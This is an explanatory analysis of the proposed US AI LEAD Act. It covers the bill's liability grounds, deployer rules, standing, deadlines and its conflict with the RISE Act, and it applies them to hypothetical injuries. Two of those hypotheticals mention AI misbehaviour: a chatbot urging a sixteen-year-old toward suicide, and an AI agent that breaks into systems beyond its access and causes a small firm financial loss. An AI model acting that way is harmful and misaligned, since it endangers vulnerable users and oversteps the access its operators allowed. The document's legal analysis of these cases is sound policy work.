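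## The AI LEAD Act: a federal right to sue over defective AI

The AI LEAD Act (the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*) would let people sue an AI developer in federal court under a federal products liability law. They would also keep their claims under state law, whereas the RISE Act would take away some of an injured person's claims.

Most of the liability rules come, often word for word, from the American Law Institute's Restatements. The drafters mixed wording from section 402A, the 1965 rule on defective products, with wording from the 1998 volume that replaced it, and the two are not always consistent.

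### What counts as AI, and what counts as harm

The U.S. Senate text defines an AI system as any software or tool that can make or assist predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions using machine learning, statistical models or "other algorithmic or computational methods." The definition covers chatbots and scan-reading tools, but also route planners and probably a spreadsheet that forecasts sales.

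A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system. Section 402A applies only to businesses that regularly sell the product. The bill has no such limit, so a student who posts a free model online could be a developer.

The definition of harm is just as broad. It includes the bodily injury and damage to other property that tort law ordinarily compensates, as well as financial and reputational injury, mental anguish, emotional distress, and "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person." It is unclear whether "highly offensive" limits only the distortion of behavior or the anguish and distress as well. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998) shows that the 1998 Restatement covers harm to persons or property and deals with economic loss in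 a separate section.

### The four grounds of liability

A claimant must show that one of four things is more likely than not true, and that it was a proximate cause of the harm:

- Careless design: the developer did not take reasonable care in designing the product. Design includes choosing the training data, training, testing and fine-tuning.
- Inadequate warning: the developer did not take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen. It need not warn about obvious risks, but courts would presume that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18.
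- Broken express warranty: the developer made a specific factual promise about the product, and the product did not live up to it.
- Defective product: the product was in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when the developer sold or distributed it. The developer is strictly liable, even if it took all possible care.

The definition of design also includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product." A developer therefore could not argue that unplanned harmful behavior falls outside the design. The claimant would still have to show that a careful developer would have prevented the behavior.

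A claimant who alleges careless design must also prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable." An app that coached children to starve themselves might meet that description. The wording on alternative designs comes from the 1998 Restatement, but the Restatement does not also require the plaintiff to prove carelessness, so design claims are harder to prove under the bill.

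Two other borrowed rules help claimants. The first allows a court to infer a defect without proof of what exactly went wrong. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it must not have resulted solely from other causes. Millentine Coates relied on this rule when she sued Ford, alleging that the airbags in her 2002 Explorer had gone off spontaneously and caused her to crash. Porter (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in that case, noted that plaintiffs typically use the rule when the product has been lost or destroyed.

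Not every state accepts the rule. In a concurring opinion in *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway*, Justice Hecht of the Supreme Court of Texas wrote that the rule does not accurately restate Texas law. The same court explained in the Ledesma truck case, which CALI reprints, that a malfunction alone is generally not enough in Texas. The bill would therefore give Texans an easier route in federal court.

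It might help less with AI than it first appears. No AI tool finds every bleed, so a single miss does not ordinarily indicate a defect. A chatbot urging a user to commit suicide would more plausibly indicate one.

Under the second rule, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation counts as defective with respect to the risks that the law addresses. Complying with the law is evidence in the developer's favor, but a court can still find the product defective. The RISE Act, by contrast, would give immunity to developers that meet its conditions.

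### Does the fourth ground require an alternative design?

The bill requires claimants to prove a safer alternative design under the first ground but does not mention this requirement under the fourth. Read literally, the bill would make the first ground almost useless for design claims, because a claimant could rely on the fourth and avoid proving either carelessness or a safer alternative.

The fourth ground takes its key phrase from section 402A, which predates the alternative-design requirement in the 1998 Restatement. The American Law Institute regards the 1998 volume as superseding section 402A, but some states disagree. Pennsylvania's highest court declined to adopt the 1998 rules. Minnesota's supreme court has held that plaintiffs can bring a design claim without proving a feasible alternative, according to Steenson. Congress could have chosen that approach deliberately.

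The text also supports the opposite reading. The alternative-design rule applies to claims that a product is "unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design," and only the fourth ground uses the words "unreasonably dangerous." The cross-reference to the first ground may be a mistake. The sponsors' summary, Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists defective design and unreasonably dangerous products as separate claims but does not mention alternative designs, so it does not settle the matter.

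A judge might prefer the second reading to avoid the problem in the Ledesma case, because the fourth ground would also let a jury find a design defect without considering a safer alternative.

However, adding the requirement to the fourth ground would weaken the bill considerably, because claimants would probably need expensive experts to describe a better model. Congress could remove the doubt by specifying whether the requirement applies to that ground.

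### Deployers, contracts and foreign developers

A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for others. A deployer is liable as a developer if it intentionally misuses the product or substantially modifies it, meaning it makes a deliberate change to its purpose or design that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. Using the product as the developer intended does not count as misuse or substantial modification.

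If the claimant has sued a solvent developer within the court's jurisdiction, the court must dismiss a deployer that has done nothing wrong under these rules. Minnesota law has long treated shops and distributors in a similar way, as Steenson explains. But if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the deployer may have to pay. It can then seek reimbursement from the developer, though that is worth little if the developer is bankrupt. A hospital would therefore have good reason to check a start-up's finances and insurance before buying its scan-reading tool.

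The bill would prohibit developers and deployers from using their terms and conditions to waive a user's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. Courts could not enforce such terms. The ban would probably block clauses that force users into private arbitration or stop them from joining a class action. A similar ban would apply to contracts between developers and deployers.

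Before offering a product in the United States, foreign developers would have to appoint an agent there to receive legal papers. If they did not, the attorney general could ask a court to stop them from offering it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) praises the same requirement in a later draft bill, because serving papers on a Chinese company through international channels is especially slow. An agent makes it easier to start a lawsuit, but a claimant who wins may still have trouble collecting from a company with no American assets.

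### Who may sue, and when

The US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals may sue. Claimants can seek damages, court orders and reasonable legal costs, and the US attorney general can also seek civil penalties.

This list does not include businesses, so a court would probably dismiss a company's claim. The bill's definition of "person" lists individuals and corporations separately, which suggests that a corporation is not an individual. Durbin and Hawley also mention only individuals and attorneys general. A company could argue that the bill defines a claimant as "any person" who brings a claim, and that "person" includes corporations. The bill's findings also mention harm to small businesses, and its main liability section is titled "Developer liability for harm to business or consumer."

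A state attorney general might be able to recover money for a business, because the bill allows an attorney general to seek other appropriate relief as well as damages "on behalf of individuals." The business would still depend on the attorney general's decision to take its case. Replacing "individual" with "person" in the list would solve the problem.

Claimants have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. This period does not run while a claimant is under 18, or while a mental illness or intellectual disability leaves them unable to make decisions about their legal rights.

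The law would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the injury happened earlier. If Congress passed it in 2027, someone who learned in 2024 that an AI system had injured them could sue until 2028. This could revive a claim that a shorter state deadline had already barred.

The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, and states may give people stronger protection. A state law that shielded AI developers from these claims would probably conflict with the bill, while one that dropped the alternative-design requirement would not.

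### What the bill would settle, and what judges would still decide

The AI LEAD Act would treat AI as a product for the federal claim, but whether AI is a product would still matter in state-law claims. The Principles' reporters have had to revise their answer to that question, and courts still approach it case by case. The American Law Institute's *Third Circuit Turns to Restatement 3rd of Torts in Products Liability Claim* (2020) describes a case in which a federal appeals court cited the 1998 Restatement on whether software was a product under New Jersey law.

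The bill does not explain what reasonable care requires. Judges would have to decide how much testing is enough, which safeguards a careful developer adds, and who is responsible when one company builds on another's model. The finished Principles could help them, since federal judges often turn to the Institute's work when a statute uses common-law terms without defining them. For example, the bill counts both developing a base model and fine-tuning it as design, so judges could adopt the reporters' way of dividing responsibility for data between the companies that do each.

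A duty to monitor is harder to fit into the bill. The Principles give that duty to the company that runs the finished system, but the bill doesn't impose it on a company that runs somebody else's system as intended. A person harmed by poor monitoring might have to sue that company for negligence under state law.

### Injuries A, B and C

In Injury A, the patient's family could sue the developer of the scan-reading tool on all four grounds. They might argue that a careful developer would have trained the tool on more scans of small bleeds, or set it to flag more doubtful cases. If the developer had advertised that the tool caught 98% of bleeds, a true rate of 90% would break that promise, but a single miss would not. The family would still face the same causation problem as under the Principles.

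The hospital used the tool as intended, so it would drop out of the federal claim unless the developer could not pay. The family could still sue the hospital and the doctor for malpractice under state law.

The bill would most help the parents in Injury B, the kind of case its findings describe. They would not have to argue about whether the chatbot is a product or about how the company marketed it. The company could not rely on an arbitration clause, and the court would presume that the risk was not obvious to a sixteen-year-old. The parents could show an alternative design by pointing to a rival chatbot that ends such conversations or directs the user to a crisis line. The company could still dispute causation or argue that the chatbot's words are protected speech.

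In Injury C, the small firm's lost income counts as harm, which is an important change from negligence law. The agent's unplanned break-in also counts as part of its design, and the firm could argue that tighter limits on the agent's access would have prevented the break-in. But the firm probably cannot sue if it is a corporation, although an owner who ran the business in their own name could. The company that operated the agent would be liable only if it had misused or substantially modified the agent, or if the developer could not pay.

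### If both bills passed

The two bills lead to opposite results in Injury A, and neither mentions the other. The AI LEAD Act makes the developer of a defective tool liable, but the RISE Act makes the developer immune when a doctor uses the tool to treat a patient, if the developer meets the bill's conditions.

Courts usually try to give effect to both statutes, and often treat a narrow rule as an exception to a broad one. The RISE Act covers only errors in professional use, so a judge would probably apply its immunity to those errors and the AI LEAD Act to everything else. If Congress had passed the AI LEAD Act later, the family could argue that it should prevail, but courts are reluctant to find that one statute has implicitly repealed part of another.

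The family might then sue the hospital. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer may have to pay when the developer "cannot otherwise be made to answer for the harm," and an immune developer arguably fits that description. The hospital would reply that it is liable only to the extent that the developer would have been, and the developer is immune. If the family won this argument, the RISE Act would protect developers by shifting their liability to hospitals, which neither sponsor has proposed.

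The RISE Act covers conduct from December 1, 2025, but the AI LEAD Act sets no starting date for the injury. A family could sue the developer over a relative's death before that date, but might not be able to if the death occurred a month later.

### The arguments for and against

Hawley sees no reason to treat AI differently from a toy car, whose maker parents can sue if the car breaks and injures their child. Durbin argues that the threat of lawsuits will force companies to design for safety. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists 12 endorsers, including child-safety groups, the trial lawyers' association and Bria AI, an AI company.

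The comparison to toy makers works well for Injury B but does not justify the whole bill. A toy maker is strictly liable for physical harm, but it does not ordinarily owe damages under that rule to a stranger who lost only money or reputation. An AI developer might owe those damages under the bill.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* argues that the act would make developers spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools instead of keeping America's lead in AI. The sponsors answer that clear rules encourage responsible innovation. They want some spending on safety, but the objection is stronger for hobbyists and makers of simple software, who fall under the same rules as OpenAI. A narrower definition of AI would address much of that objection.

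Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) raises concerns that applying the law to past injuries may be unfair and may violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment. Congress can generally apply civil liability to past conduct if it does so clearly and has a rational reason. Developers already owed reasonable care under state law, so they can hardly claim surprise when sued over careless design that caused a death. They have a stronger objection to new liability for financial losses and to civil penalties for conduct that was lawful at the time.

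Barnes & Thornburg also question whether a plaintiff can identify a defect "at the time of sale" in a system that keeps learning. This is difficult for products that change with use, but less so for models that stay fixed between updates, because a court could treat each update as a new distribution.

Free speech may be the hardest objection to answer. *Reason* notes that the First Amendment shields social media platforms from a duty of care over the posts their algorithms promote, and that it is unsettled whether AI companies have the same protection. The bill's findings assert that it regulates products "without implicating expressive speech," but Congress cannot settle a constitutional question by declaration. The distinction in *Garcia* between a chatbot's design and its speech could support many claims under the bill, but it is hard to apply to reputational injury, where the harm comes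 from what the system said.

The Foundation for American Innovation criticizes a federal products liability claim as a departure from tradition, because federal courts have applied state tort law to such cases since a 1938 Supreme Court decision. That decision stops federal judges from creating general common law, but Congress can still pass a statute. The more serious, practical concern is that the bill keeps state claims, so developers would have to follow a new federal standard on top of the state ones.

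### Status and later proposals

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee and had not voted on it by late August 2026. U.S. Senate records list Hawley as a cosponsor from the start. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, joined on March 18, 2026.

On the same day, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft of nearly 300 pages that incorporates the bill, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*. Her office's summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, lists the same four grounds and the same rule for deployers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the same types of harm and the "manifestly unreasonable" exception. Manatt thought the draft unlikely to advance as written (*Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory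 Landscape*, 2026).

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, Graham (2026) reported on October 1 in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors struggle to use the existing hacking law because they must prove that a defendant knew the access was unauthorized. The new bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill addresses Injury C more directly than the AI LEAD Act does.

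Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, followed with a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

In September, Senate leaders were discussing a narrower duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design against catastrophic risks and would block some state laws on the same risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The AI LEAD Act would instead let states pass stricter laws.
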